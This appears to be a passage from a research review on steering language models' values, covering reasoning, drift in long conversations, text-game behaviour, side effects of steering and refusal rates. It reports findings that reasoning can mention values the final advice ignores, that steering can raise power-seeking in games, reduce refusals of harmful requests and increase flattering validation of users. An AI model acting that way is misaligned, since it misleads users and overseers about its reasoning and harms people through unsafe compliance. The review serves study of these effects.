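Reasoning made the match worse in three of the four models. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, where a model discusses values in its reasoning but then gives advice that doesn't follow them. Power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice, while security and universalism more often appeared in both. The researchers suggest that training for safe and socially acceptable answers filters the more self-interested values out of the final advice.

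Some of that loss may be harmless, because a good adviser considers points that don't belong in the final recommendation. Scoring counts a value the advice never mentions as neutral, so short, focused advice can lower the score. The reasoning also followed a fixed four-step prompt, and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better with it, so the result may not apply to newer models trained to reason.

Correcting the finished advice worked better than correcting the reasoning. Rakshit and colleagues built a system that compares a text with the model's stated values, plans changes and rewrites the text. Two rounds of rewriting raised GPT-4o's score for direct advice from 0.451 to 0.577. Two rounds of repairs to the reasoning raised the score for advice given after reasoning only slightly, from 0.432 to 0.444.

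The system used the same kind of judge that produced the final scores, so it may have learned to score well with that judge. But human readers who didn't know which version was which also preferred the rewritten advice in about two-thirds of comparisons, excluding ties. Researchers could use the same procedure for steering by replacing the model's stated values with a target profile, but this study didn't test that.

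### Long conversations

Even if a model's first reply expresses the right values, later ones may not. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this problem in 21 models. The models played fictional characters, such as Gandalf, or real people. After a short conversation about an unrelated topic, such as chess or grammar, they answered the PVQ. If Gandalf scores higher than most characters on benevolence after talking about chess, he should also do so after talking about grammar.

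When models played fictional characters, Mixtral 8x7B was the most stable. The order of its characters on a given value after one conversation topic correlated with their order after another at 0.43 on average. Kovač and colleagues cite human studies that found equivalent correlations of 0.57 for children across a two-year period and 0.66 for young adults across eight years. Mixtral's correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.15 as the conversations grew from 3 to 43 messages. Each character's own ranking of the ten values stayed fairly stable, but the characters drifted toward a similar profile.

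The models in that study are now old, but newer research on other kinds of persona has found similar fading. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The models' responses gradually became more like those of a model without a persona, especially in goal-directed conversations.

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, had seven models play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms for 18 turns. The models' self-descriptions stayed stable, but observer ratings of how strongly they expressed the persona tended to decline. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) reports a decline of 11% for the strongest personas in unscripted conversations and almost none in scripted ones. Giving a model the PVQ at the end of a conversation could therefore miss a change visible in the conversation.

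These newer studies did not measure Schwartz values. Kim and colleagues measured them and found that the effect of their benevolence prompt weakened over 100 questions, but no user argued against the model. A simulated user did argue against it in some of Liscio and colleagues' ten-turn conversations. Five of their ten scenarios involved a conflict between self-direction and security, and the other five involved one between universalism and power. By default, all three models favored self-direction and universalism.

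When the user and the steering favored opposing values, the model usually followed the value it favored by default, in 39 of the 48 combinations of model, steering method, value pair and direction. It made little difference whether the user or the steering favored that value. Steering toward security or power is therefore likely to fail when the user disagrees, while steering toward self-direction may seem more effective than it is because the model already favors it.

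Steering that works on the first reply can also weaken later in the conversation. In one test by Liscio and colleagues, the prompt promoted self-direction and the user promoted security. They scored each turn by subtracting the standardized score for security from the one for self-direction, so a positive number means self-direction is ahead. Qwen3 14B started at 2.10, dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 on the second turn and stayed there. Llama 3.1 70B fell more slowly, from 1.13 to 0.40, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. Qwen3 looked the most successfully steered of the three on the first turn, but by the tenth it was the least.

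Steering does not explain all of this fall, since Qwen3's score also dropped by 0.87 when neither the model nor the user was instructed to promote a value. Every version of a scenario began with the same message, which drew a strongly value-laden first reply.

Liscio and colleagues also tried to correct drift as it happened. In one method, a model judge checked each reply and added a reminder to the prompt if the reply strayed from the target value. For self-direction and security, this worked no better than an ordinary prompt. Another method strengthened the steering vector when the activations pointed the wrong way, but the text still became repetitive, only later.

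The classifier that produces these scores processes the whole conversation so far, including the user's messages. Some of the apparent drift may therefore come from the user's messages rather than a change in the model's replies. The researchers did not check the classifier against human judgments of the conversations.

### Actions with consequences

Nie and colleagues tested their adapters for achievement and power on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which each choice affects what happens next. The model reads a scene and picks from a list of actions, with instructions to complete certain achievements and earn as many points as possible. The benchmark also tracks power-seeking and ethical violations. The table shows how the scores differ from the control model's.

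| Lowered value | Model | Game score | Power-seeking | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Falcon3 7B | −9.55 | +0.61 | −1.43 |
| Achievement | Llama 3.1 8B | −3.08 | −2.06 | −0.54 |
| Achievement | Qwen3 8B | −7.30 | −3.76 | −4.95 |
| Power | Falcon3 7B | −5.20 | −1.69 | −3.25 |
| Power | Llama 3.1 8B | −2.21 | +5.45 | +3.26 |
| Power | Qwen3 8B | +6.64 | 0.00 | −2.12 |

Lowering achievement reduced the game score in all three models, as expected if success had become a lower priority. Nie and colleagues consider this their clearest result in the games, because the survey statements and the game are both about reaching goals. But lowering power also reduced the score in Falcon3 and Llama, and in Llama the drop was almost as large as the one from lowering achievement. Some of the decline may therefore come from worse play in general. The two values had clearly different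 effects only in Qwen3.

Lowering the value placed on power had no consistent effect on power-seeking, and Llama's power-seeking increased. Nie and colleagues point out that their survey statements mostly describe legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, while the benchmark measures power-seeking and harm during a game. Han and colleagues increased power-seeking in text games by steering activations toward power, so the weak result here may be due more to the training statements than to the value itself.

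Kovač and colleagues used a simpler task, in which a character decides how many of ten coins to give a beggar. In the more stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence gave more, but the correlation was below 0.3 even for the best model. A correlation this weak may be realistic, since Skimina and colleagues found that most links between a value and a single behavior are weak in people too. A more serious problem is that the most generous characters after one conversation were often not the most generous after another. The correlation between topics was 0.31 at best.

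These tests use imaginary coins and fictional worlds, and the game prompt specifies the model's goal. An assistant that manages someone's budget or sends messages for them has to infer which values are at stake, and its mistakes affect real people. None of these experiments tested a steered profile under those conditions.

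## What else changes when one value is steered?

Steering one value often moves others, as Schwartz's theory predicts. Raising achievement should also raise power, its neighbor on Schwartz's circle of values, and lower benevolence and universalism, which are on the other side. How closely steered models follow this pattern varies widely with the steering method. Steering can also change behavior that has little to do with the chosen value, such as how readily a model refuses a harmful request.

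### When is a shift in another value a mistake?

Whether a change in the other values counts as a success or an error depends on the experiment's goal. To simulate a person driven by achievement, a researcher needs the neighboring values to rise too, as they did with Rozen and colleagues' value anchor. In their experiments, however, Nie and colleagues treated any change in the other nine values as an unwanted side effect.

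A full target profile sets a target for every value, so it determines whether a change in another value is an error. Suppose a company wants an assistant that scores 5 for both achievement and benevolence, and its default scores are 4 and 5, respectively. If steering raises achievement to 5 but lowers benevolence to 4, the model misses the target profile, even though the drop in benevolence fits Schwartz's circle, which places the two values in opposition.

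Schwartz's circle is based mostly on correlations across people. We assume more when we use it to predict how changing one value affects the others within a single model. The assumption is reasonable, since the theory explains the correlations by real conflicts between goals.

Changes in safety or honesty are easier to judge. Someone who asks for a more creative assistant isn't asking for more help with cybercrime.

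### Do steering vectors form a circle?

*Steering Geometry* tests whether the steering vectors for different values are arranged like the values themselves. The researchers built a dataset of 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that does not. About 97% of the examples come from the collection of arguments that Kang and colleagues used for value injection. The dataset covers Schwartz's 19 refined values plus objectivity, a form of universalism that computer scientists added.

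With 20 values spaced evenly around a circle, neighbors are 18° apart. The predicted similarity of two values that are $k$ steps apart is

$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

The predicted similarity is 0.95 for neighboring values, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. To remove what the 20 vectors share, the researchers subtracted their average from each one. They calculated the cosine similarity of all 190 pairs and used rank correlation to compare the results with the predictions.

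They tested seven ways of making vectors. Four start from the difference between a model's activations for the two kinds of answer, as in the averaging recipe. The other three optimize a vector for its effect on the output, so they can produce any direction that makes the model choose the answer that expresses the target value. The gain in the table is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model picks that answer.

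| Method | Match with the circle, Qwen3.5 9B | Gain, Qwen3.5 9B | Match with the circle, Llama 3.1 8B | Gain, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations without steering | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |
| From activations: SAS | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| From activations: CAA (simple averaging) | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| From activations: SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| From activations: ODESteer | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
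| Optimized for output: BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| Optimized for output: OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| Optimized for output: COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

On Qwen, OPT moved the target value about as much as SphericalSteer did, but its vectors bore almost no relation to the circle. The two methods would have looked equal if only the target value had been tested. The comparison is less clean on Llama, because three of the activation-based methods also gained more than twice as much as the output-optimized ones. ODESteer allows a closer comparison because its gain was about the same as that of the output-optimized methods. Its correlation with the circle was 0.31, while theirs ranged from −0.05 to 0.11.

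Even the best match is loose, since a correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ranked similarities. The published significance levels are also overstated, because they were calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, when all of them come from the same 20 vectors.

Some of the match may come from the labels, because many of the arguments express several values. Neighboring values can share examples, which alone would make their vectors more alike. The researchers checked this with a new sample in which about half of the examples had a single label. The correlation for simple averaging fell from 0.46 to 0.32 on Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 on Llama. Both correlations were still far above those for the output-optimized methods, none of which exceeded 0.08. Paraphrasing every question and answer made little difference to simple averaging, so the arrangement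 doesn't seem to depend on particular words.

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, weakened the match for every method. On Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.33 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.24 for simple averaging. It also fell for the model's own activations, from 0.22 to 0.13, so the change is probably in the model and not only in how the vectors are made. This comparison covers only one pair of models. Chat models given a value prompt still produce a recognizable circle on the PVQ, so the human pattern can still appear in assistants' answers.

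Larger models matched the circle better within each family. With simple averaging, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models, and from 0.13 to 0.41 across three sizes of Gemma 3. The claim that newer families do better is less certain, because the paper gives two correlations for simple averaging on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.37 in its comparison of families and 0.50 in its comparison of methods. By the second figure, Llama would score higher than the newer Qwen3.5 9B.

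### Do neighbors rise and opposites fall?

To test whether the arrangement of the vectors affects what a model does, the researchers steered toward each of the 20 values in turn and measured how often the model picked answers that expressed each of the other 19, which gave 380 results per method. Some vectors raise almost every value, and some values are easy to raise, so the researchers subtracted the average for each vector and the average for each value before looking for a pattern.

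That adjustment makes a "drop" relative to the average change across values. Suppose steering toward benevolence raises universalism by 8 points, tradition by 5 and power by 2. After subtracting the average of 5, the results are +3, 0 and −3. Power now has a negative score even though the model chose it more often than before. When *Steering Geometry* reports that steering suppresses opposing values, those values may still have risen, but by less than the average.

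To see whether the effect fades with distance, the researchers averaged the adjusted results for values at each distance from one to ten steps apart. They scored each method by how consistently these averages fell, with 1 for a fall at every step. On Qwen, the activation-based methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83 and the output-optimized ones between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama, the activation-based methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99. The rest scored below zero, which means distant values tended to benefit more than near ones.

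Shared labels are a bigger problem in this test than for the vectors. An argument about crime can carry the labels for both personal and societal security. If steering toward personal security makes the model choose that argument, that choice also counts toward societal security, even though the model may have responded only to personal security. The check with single-label examples covered only the arrangement of the vectors.

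The researchers also report that a method's match with the circle predicts these effects better than its gain on the target does, with correlations higher by 0.06 on one measure and 0.18 on another. Seven methods on two models give only 14 points to compare, too few to support differences this small. It is safer to conclude that simple averaging tends to move neighboring values along with the target, while a vector optimized for output may move other values in ways the theory doesn't predict. Averaging is therefore a sensible choice for simulating typical people. For an unusual profile, neither kind of method offers a way to hold the other values fixed.

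### Measuring how values move together

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, count any coordinated movement of other values as a tax, even when its effects are good. Their dataset has 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries. For each scene and each of 56 specific values from Schwartz's theory, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it. The paper sometimes gives the total number of actions, 29,568, as its number of scenarios.

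A model rates the actions on a five-point scale before and after steering. Chen and Shen convert the ratings to scores from −1 to 1, reverse the sign for actions that go against a value, and average the scores that belong to each of the ten basic values. The gain is the average change in the target value. To measure the tax, they take the changes in two values across all the scenes and calculate their rank correlation. With $R$ as the table of correlations among the ten values, the printed formula for the overall tax is

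$$\text{nVAT} = \frac{\lVert R \rVert_F}{\sqrt{10}}$$

where $\lVert R \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries.

This measure can miss a large side effect. In the invented example below, steering raises security in three scenes.

| Value | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Average change | Correlation with security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.4 | – |
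| Conformity | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 1 |
| Self-direction | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | None |

Self-direction changes the most, but it adds nothing to the tax because it changes by the same amount everywhere. Chen and Shen define a second measure that would detect this change, the average change in each of the other values divided by the gain, but their main results rely on the correlations.

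The formula as written also can't produce the published results. Every value has a correlation of 1 with itself, so the ten diagonal entries of $R$ alone make the tax at least 1, but the reported taxes for prompts range from 0.09 to 0.15. The paper's correlation charts leave out the diagonal, and the calculation probably does too. In that case, a tax of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.04 between two values. But Chen and Shen also describe the tax as the average size of the correlations, which would make the typical correlation about 0.12.

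Neither figure is clearly above chance. The test set holds about 80 scenes, and if each counts as one observation, two completely unrelated values would typically show a correlation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{80-1}} \approx 0.11$$

in one direction or the other. The gains point the same way. Across four models and four target values, prompts produced gains from −0.18 to 0.83, yet the tax hardly varied. If steering made the values move together, the strongest steering should have produced a visibly higher tax.

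Chen and Shen recalculated the tax many times with 80% of the scenes and got similar results, which shows that a few odd scenes don't determine the figure but not that it exceeds chance. They also found that conformity, tradition and security often had the highest correlations whichever value they steered, and took this as a sign of human value structure. The pattern could also arise if every comparison for a model subtracts the same pre-steering ratings, because any quirks in those ratings would recur in every comparison. Steering the model with a prompt unrelated to values would show how much of the tax appears even without steering toward a value.

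### Prompts, SFT and DPO compared

Chen and Shen also compared training methods on Qwen3 4B. For the results below, the prompts contained eight worked examples of decisions. The training figures are averages over the available checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). A positive gain means the target moved in the intended direction.

| Target | Prompt, gain (tax) | SFT, gain (tax) | DPO, gain (tax) |
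|---|---|---|---|
| Raise security | 0.16 (0.11) | −0.12 (0.10) | −0.15 (0.12) |
| Lower power | 0.09 (0.10) | −0.01 (0.12) | 0.09 (0.14) |
| Lower hedonism | 0.45 (0.09) | 0.07 (0.12) | 0.09 (0.12) |
| Lower stimulation | 0.56 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.11) | 0.08 (0.11) |

In their discussion, Chen and Shen write that SFT achieves higher gains with a modest rise in the tax, while DPO achieves comparable or higher gains with a higher tax. Their figures support this only for stimulation, where the tax is the same for both methods. For power, the case they discuss in detail, DPO moved the target on average, but SFT did not. Both methods moved security the wrong way. The hedonism result for SFT comes from a single checkpoint.

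The clearest difference in the table is between prompting and training. Prompting produced by far the largest gains on three of the four values and tied with DPO on power, and its tax was not consistently higher. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that DPO on short value statements hardly affected moral judgments, although their training data were different.

One of Chen and Shen's examples, set at a crowded free health fair, is more informative than the averages. Before steering, the model guides families to the right services and offers to watch their children. After steering against power, it avoids directing anyone and waits quietly while the families manage by themselves. On the circle, lowering power should allow more benevolence, but the model became less helpful. It seems to have treated any initiative as an exercise of power. Chen and Shen chose the example for its large change,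 so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Harmful requests

Choi and colleagues tested models trained on Schwartz profiles with the value injection method and found them more prone to harmful behavior than the original model. In standard safety tests, however, these models were only slightly riskier than models fine-tuned for other purposes. Much of the added risk therefore seems to come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Choi and colleagues attribute the rest to the values, because the models write in line with their profiles and some values are associated with particular kinds of harm.

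Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of side effects in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, using 15 "AI values" instead of Schwartz's. They argue that his framework assumes a being with coherent preferences about the world and is hard to express in conversation. The AI values are traits that can appear in a reply, such as empathy, honesty, creativity, privacy and humor, plus deception and violence as negative cases. For each trait, they collected pairs of answers in which only one answer expressed it, then used DPO to train adapters to prefer that answer. They did this for eight versions of OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo.

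Steering a model toward one trait also raised related traits, as one would expect from Schwartz's circle of values. Models steered toward creativity also expressed innovation, and those steered toward justice also expressed fairness. But these pairs are near-synonyms, and a language model assigned the labels, so the result provides little evidence about less closely related values.

To test safety, Arora and colleagues gave the models 500 harmful instructions. Steering toward empathy, honesty, legality or privacy made refusals more common, while steering toward violence or deception made them less common. Surprisingly, steering toward creativity reduced refusals more than either of those negative traits. Differences in the amount of training data may help explain this, since there were 30,779 pairs for creativity but only 1,780 for deception and 637 for violence, and the models rarely expressed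 those two traits even after training. Creativity may have reduced refusals more than violence because the steering toward it was more effective, even if violence would be more harmful at equal strength.

The result matters for Schwartz profiles because creativity is one of the specific values within self-direction, so a researcher who steers toward self-direction has good reason to test refusals afterward. It does not show that such steering makes a model unsafe, since self-direction is much broader than creativity and the study did not steer toward it. There is also good reason to test refusals after steering with vectors made from prompted answers, because Han and colleagues found that these vectors can carry a general tendency to comply.

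### Flattery and human-like language

Arora and colleagues also measured 14 kinds of human-like behavior, such as claiming to have feelings or personal experiences. Steering toward any of the 15 traits made the models express more empathy for users and validate them more. Open-mindedness had the strongest effect on empathy in Mistral's chat version, and humor led that model to claim a physical body. But the steered models expressed fewer desires of their own than the originals.

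The paper describes the steered models as more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter or agree with the user, but the evidence in its main experiments is an increase in validation. Telling someone that their frustration makes sense differs from agreeing with a false claim, so a test of sycophancy would need to check whether the model gives in when the user is wrong. The concern is still reasonable, because Arora and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models to be warmer increased both sycophancy and factual errors. Their own models' scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the average change ranged from a drop of 5.6 for Llama's base model to a rise of 4.2 for its chat version.

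It is also uncertain what caused these effects. The models in the safety and human-likeness tests had both the adapter and a prompt that told them to express the trait. In chat models, the prompt did most of the work:

| Model | No steering | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
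| Mistral NeMo, chat | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

The figures show how often the target trait appeared in answers about political topics, averaged over the 15 traits. Training alone added less than two points in the chat models, so the prompt may also account for many of the side effects. The baseline was also the original model rather than one trained on a mixture of answers that favored no trait. When 15 very different traits all produce more validation, a shared cause is likely, such as the style of the answers in the training data or the mere presence of a prompt about values. A control adapter like Nie and colleagues' would help separate these causes.

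### Predicting side effects with a causal graph

If side effects can't be avoided, it would help to know them in advance. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which values influence which others in Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. They are a different team from the one that introduced value injection. They used 17 psychological dimensions from the ValueBench benchmark. These include achievement, but also resilience, social cynicism and anxiety disorder, which are not Schwartz values.

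The researchers steered the models either with a prompt that described a person's name, gender, job and personality type, or with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. With the autoencoder, they took 25 features that were active on the words "your values" in the prompt and multiplied them by 100, one at a time.

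Combining 101 role settings with 25 features gave 2,525 sets of questionnaire scores. From these, an algorithm drew a graph of which values likely influence which others. It started with a link between every two values and deleted the link if they were statistically independent once other values were held constant. It then worked out the direction of influence where the data allowed. For comparison, GPT-4o drew a reference graph guided by Schwartz's theory.

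The test used 25 new roles and new questions. When a value changed, the values downstream of it in the graph should have changed too, and the rest should have stayed the same. The table shows how often values in each group changed.

| Model and steering | Discovered graph, downstream | Discovered graph, others | Reference graph, downstream | Reference graph, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompt | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
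| Gemma, feature | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, role prompt | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, feature | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The discovered graph has some predictive power, most clearly for feature steering on Llama. But around half of the values it predicted would stay the same changed. The researchers present the graph as a way to reduce unexpected effects. It does this only by helping people predict more of the effects, not by preventing the values from changing.

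The reference graph's predictions were worse than chance, since the values it marked as downstream changed less often than the others in every row. Kang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' values are structured differently from people's. The result is weak evidence against Schwartz's circle, because his theory describes which values are compatible, not which values cause others to change, and GPT-4o had to extend it to dimensions it was never meant to cover. The score also counts a change in either direction, so it can't show whether opposing values fell when they should have.

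Steering with features changed fewer dimensions than role prompts did, on average 4.3 of the 17 in Gemma and 4.2 in Llama, compared with 14.6 and 7.7. But a role prompt gives the model a new name, job and personality, which is bound to change many answers, so a prompt that names one value is a fairer comparison. The best features were more effective than such a prompt at raising the target value in Gemma and lowering it in Llama, but less effective at lowering it in Gemma and raising it in Llama.

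### Can a vector isolate one value?

Mittal and colleagues tried to prevent side effects by making the vectors for different workplace values less alike. Their method, VIAS, omits one value at a time from the prompt. They kept a pair of answers only if a model judge found that the omission made the answer stop complying with that value, and that both answers still complied with at least half of the others. Of roughly 2,965 candidate pairs per model, 384 passed for Qwen2.5 7B, 753 for Phi-3.5 mini and 803 for Mistral 7B. The pairs that passed can still differ on up to half of the other values, so they don't perfectly isolate the omitted one.

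The researchers tested each vector by itself on 16 new scenarios per value. They divided the average change in compliance with the target value by the average size of the changes in the other values. If steering raised the target by 6 points and moved the others by 3 points on average, the ratio would be 2. The ratios were −0.53 for Qwen, −0.14 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi. Steering Qwen and Mistral toward a value made them comply with it slightly less on average, and even on Phi the other values moved more than the target did.

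Phi had the best ratio even though its vectors still overlapped far more than those of the other two models. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that reducing the overlap between vectors makes it easier to steer one value without changing others. One reason may be that a single action often expresses several values. For example, an employee who reports a data leak is acting on honesty, privacy and accountability, so no vector can make the model choose that action and express only one of them.

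VIAS was more useful when added to a value prompt, on Phi and Qwen as well as Mistral. The share of answers that complied with every relevant value rose from 60.5% to 72.6% on Phi and from 67.4% to 69.6% on Qwen, though only Phi's improvement was statistically significant. The researchers also replaced the single combined vector with one built only from the values relevant to each scenario. Without a value prompt, this raised compliance by two points on Mistral but lowered it by one or two on the other models. If each vector controlled its own value, using only the relevant ones should have helped on all three.

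## Which values resist steering, and what does that show about a model's defaults?

No value resists steering in every experiment. Conformity hardly responds to some methods, but with another it responds about as well as other values do. Results for achievement are just as mixed. Steered advice is an especially poor match for people who put power first, but mainly because the unsteered model starts so far from their priorities.

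### What "universal default" can mean

The claim that models have a universal default can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Many models share the default | Default profiles of many models |
| Steering can't move the default | The same model's profile with and without steering |
| The default returns when steering weakens | Repeated measurements after steering has worked |

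Models could share a default value profile that steering easily changes, just as phones of one brand may come with the same ringtone, which any owner can change in seconds. A single model could also have an unusual default that steering cannot change.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* provides evidence that models share a default. It asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions and compared their answers on Schwartz's ten values with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The models formed a tight cluster at the edge of the human data. By the paper's distance measure, the two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from their closest country. About 92% of the squared distance came from differences in average scores. Answers from 11 of 21 representative models also varied less than those of any country's population, which is less surprising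 because one model answering repeatedly is more like one person than like a country.

It is less clear which values this shared default favors. The larger closed models mostly resembled a type of human respondent, about a tenth of the total, with high scores for stimulation, power and self-direction. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, who studied advice, by contrast describe their models' default as prosocial and cautious. The difference may arise because surveys and requests for advice bring out different priorities.

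*Do LLMs Have Values?* also calls models rigid, meaning that they keep returning to the same stances and resist correction. It introduces the idea with a task in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each predicted the emoji in a tweet five times. The models' consistency exceeded their accuracy by 39 and 53 percentage points, so they often repeated the same wrong answer. The test included no attempt to correct them, so it shows that models can be consistently wrong but not that they resist steering.

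A default can also return after steering has worked, possibly because a prompt adds to the default without removing it. In Liscio and colleagues' conversations, for example, Llama 3.1 8B drifted back to universalism. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* found that default and prompted values rely on partly separate internal directions, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, similarly distinguish "default collapse", where a model nearly always expresses one perspective when nobody specifies another, from "steerability loss", where a model can no longer adopt another perspective on request. They point out that neither implies the other.

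### Whose priorities does steered advice match least?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh broke down their results by each person's highest value. The table shows the rank correlation between a person's priorities and the values in the advice, for eight of the 19 values. Schwartz's refined list splits power into dominance and resources. The steered Llama model used DPO adapters and a prompt with the relevant values, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used only the prompt.

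| Person's highest value | Llama, unsteered | Llama, steered | Gain | Gemini, unsteered | Gemini, steered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | −0.04 | 0.41 | 0.45 | −0.08 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Resources | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Personal security | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Self-direction of action | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
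| Tradition | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Nature | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Caring | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

On Llama, people who put dominance first had the lowest or tied-lowest score with all six methods that used values. People who put achievement first also scored below average with every method. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that self-enhancement values are the hardest to steer.

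Among people who put power first, those who prioritized resources gained more from steering than any other group on Llama, and those who prioritized dominance also gained more than average. Both groups still finished low because they started at or below zero, where the model's priorities were unrelated to theirs or slightly reversed. The gap between the three self-enhancement values and the five self-transcendence values narrowed from 0.20 before steering to 0.13 after it.

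Achievement is a better candidate for a value that resists steering. The group that put it first had the smallest gain of the 19 groups on Gemini and on Qwen3 8B, and one of the three smallest on Llama. But each group contains only eight people, chosen for their unusual profiles, so small differences between groups mean little.

Even for dominance, resistance depended on the prompt. Giving Llama the full profile of 19 values raised the correlation for people who put dominance first only from −0.04 to 0.04, while a prompt with just the relevant values raised it to 0.23. Testing only the full profile could have made the default look nearly impossible to move.

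The Gemini results show the same general pattern, with smaller differences. With the prompt, people whose highest value has a social focus, such as caring or tradition, averaged 0.375, and those whose highest value has a personal focus, such as power or hedonism, averaged 0.330. But people who put hedonism first scored 0.42, as high as any group, and those who put resources first, also a personal value, did as well as those who put nature first.

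### Is there room to raise a value?

Steering could be uneven across values for at least four reasons. A value's default may already be too high to raise, a model judge may score self-interested advice too low, the description of a value may be poor, or training may have pushed the model toward prosocial answers.

Nie and colleagues ran into the first problem when they reversed their main experiment and trained models to give every survey statement about a value the highest rating. This table shows the change in the models' verdicts on Reddit disputes, in percent, with positive numbers for changes in the intended direction.

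| Raised value | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 3.5 | 8.5 | 14.2 |
| Self-direction | 1.5 | 6.5 | 11.9 |
| Power | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Benevolence | 1.4 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Universalism | 0.3 | 5.1 | −2.5 |
| Security | −2.1 | 2.8 | −2.5 |
| Conformity | 0.7 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Average when raising a value | 0.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Average when lowering a value | 5.0 | 10.5 | 18.3 |

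The averages cover all ten values and give more weight to those with more posts. Nie and colleagues suggest that raising a value has less effect than lowering it partly because the default ratings are already high. If a model rates a statement 5 by default, training can raise the rating by only one point but can lower it by four. If verdicts moved in proportion to ratings, raising a value would have a quarter of the effect of lowering it. It actually had 12% of the effect for Falcon3 and Qwen3 and 34% for Llama, so the ceiling on ratings could plausibly account for much of the difference between raising and lowering.

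A ceiling explains less about why some values rose more than others. Ratings can't fall below 1, so the drops in the original experiment give a minimum for each default. Ratings for achievement fell by 2.6 to 3.3 points, so they started at 3.6 or higher and had at most 2.4 points left to rise. Ratings for power fell by only 1.5 to 1.9 points, so power may have had up to 3.5 points of room. Yet raising achievement moved the verdicts much more than raising power did. This isn't conclusive, because the drops for power may have been small for another reason, such as training that only partly worked.

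The verdicts also have a ceiling. If a model already assigns a 95% probability to the verdict that favors security, raising security can add at most five percentage points, whatever happens to the survey ratings. This might explain why lowering security in Qwen3 had an effect of 60.7%, but raising it moved the verdicts slightly in the wrong direction. A high default may also have limited the effect of Kim and colleagues' prompts for more security.

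Neither ceiling explains why people who put power first had low scores in the advice experiment. The unsteered advice gave their priorities little weight, so their scores had plenty of room to rise, and they rose more than average. To test the ceiling directly, researchers could pick statements that a model rates 3 by default and train it to rate some of them 1 and others 5. They would also need disputes on which the model is undecided. If raising a value still had less effect than lowering it, lack of room could not explain the difference.

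### Do the judge or the wording cause the difference?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge of logical quality marks down self-interested content, partly because of how it scored different kinds of values. With only the prompt, answers steered toward two personal values scored 3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for two social values. The researchers see this gap as a sign of the judge's bias because the prompt changes which values the advice emphasizes. When activation steering was added, the score for personal values fell to 2.78.

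Another possibility is that models really do argue less well for self-interested choices. The human ratings can't settle this because the published comparison is by method, not by value. People also disagreed a lot about logical quality. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement was 0.10 between two people and 0.21 between a person and the judge.

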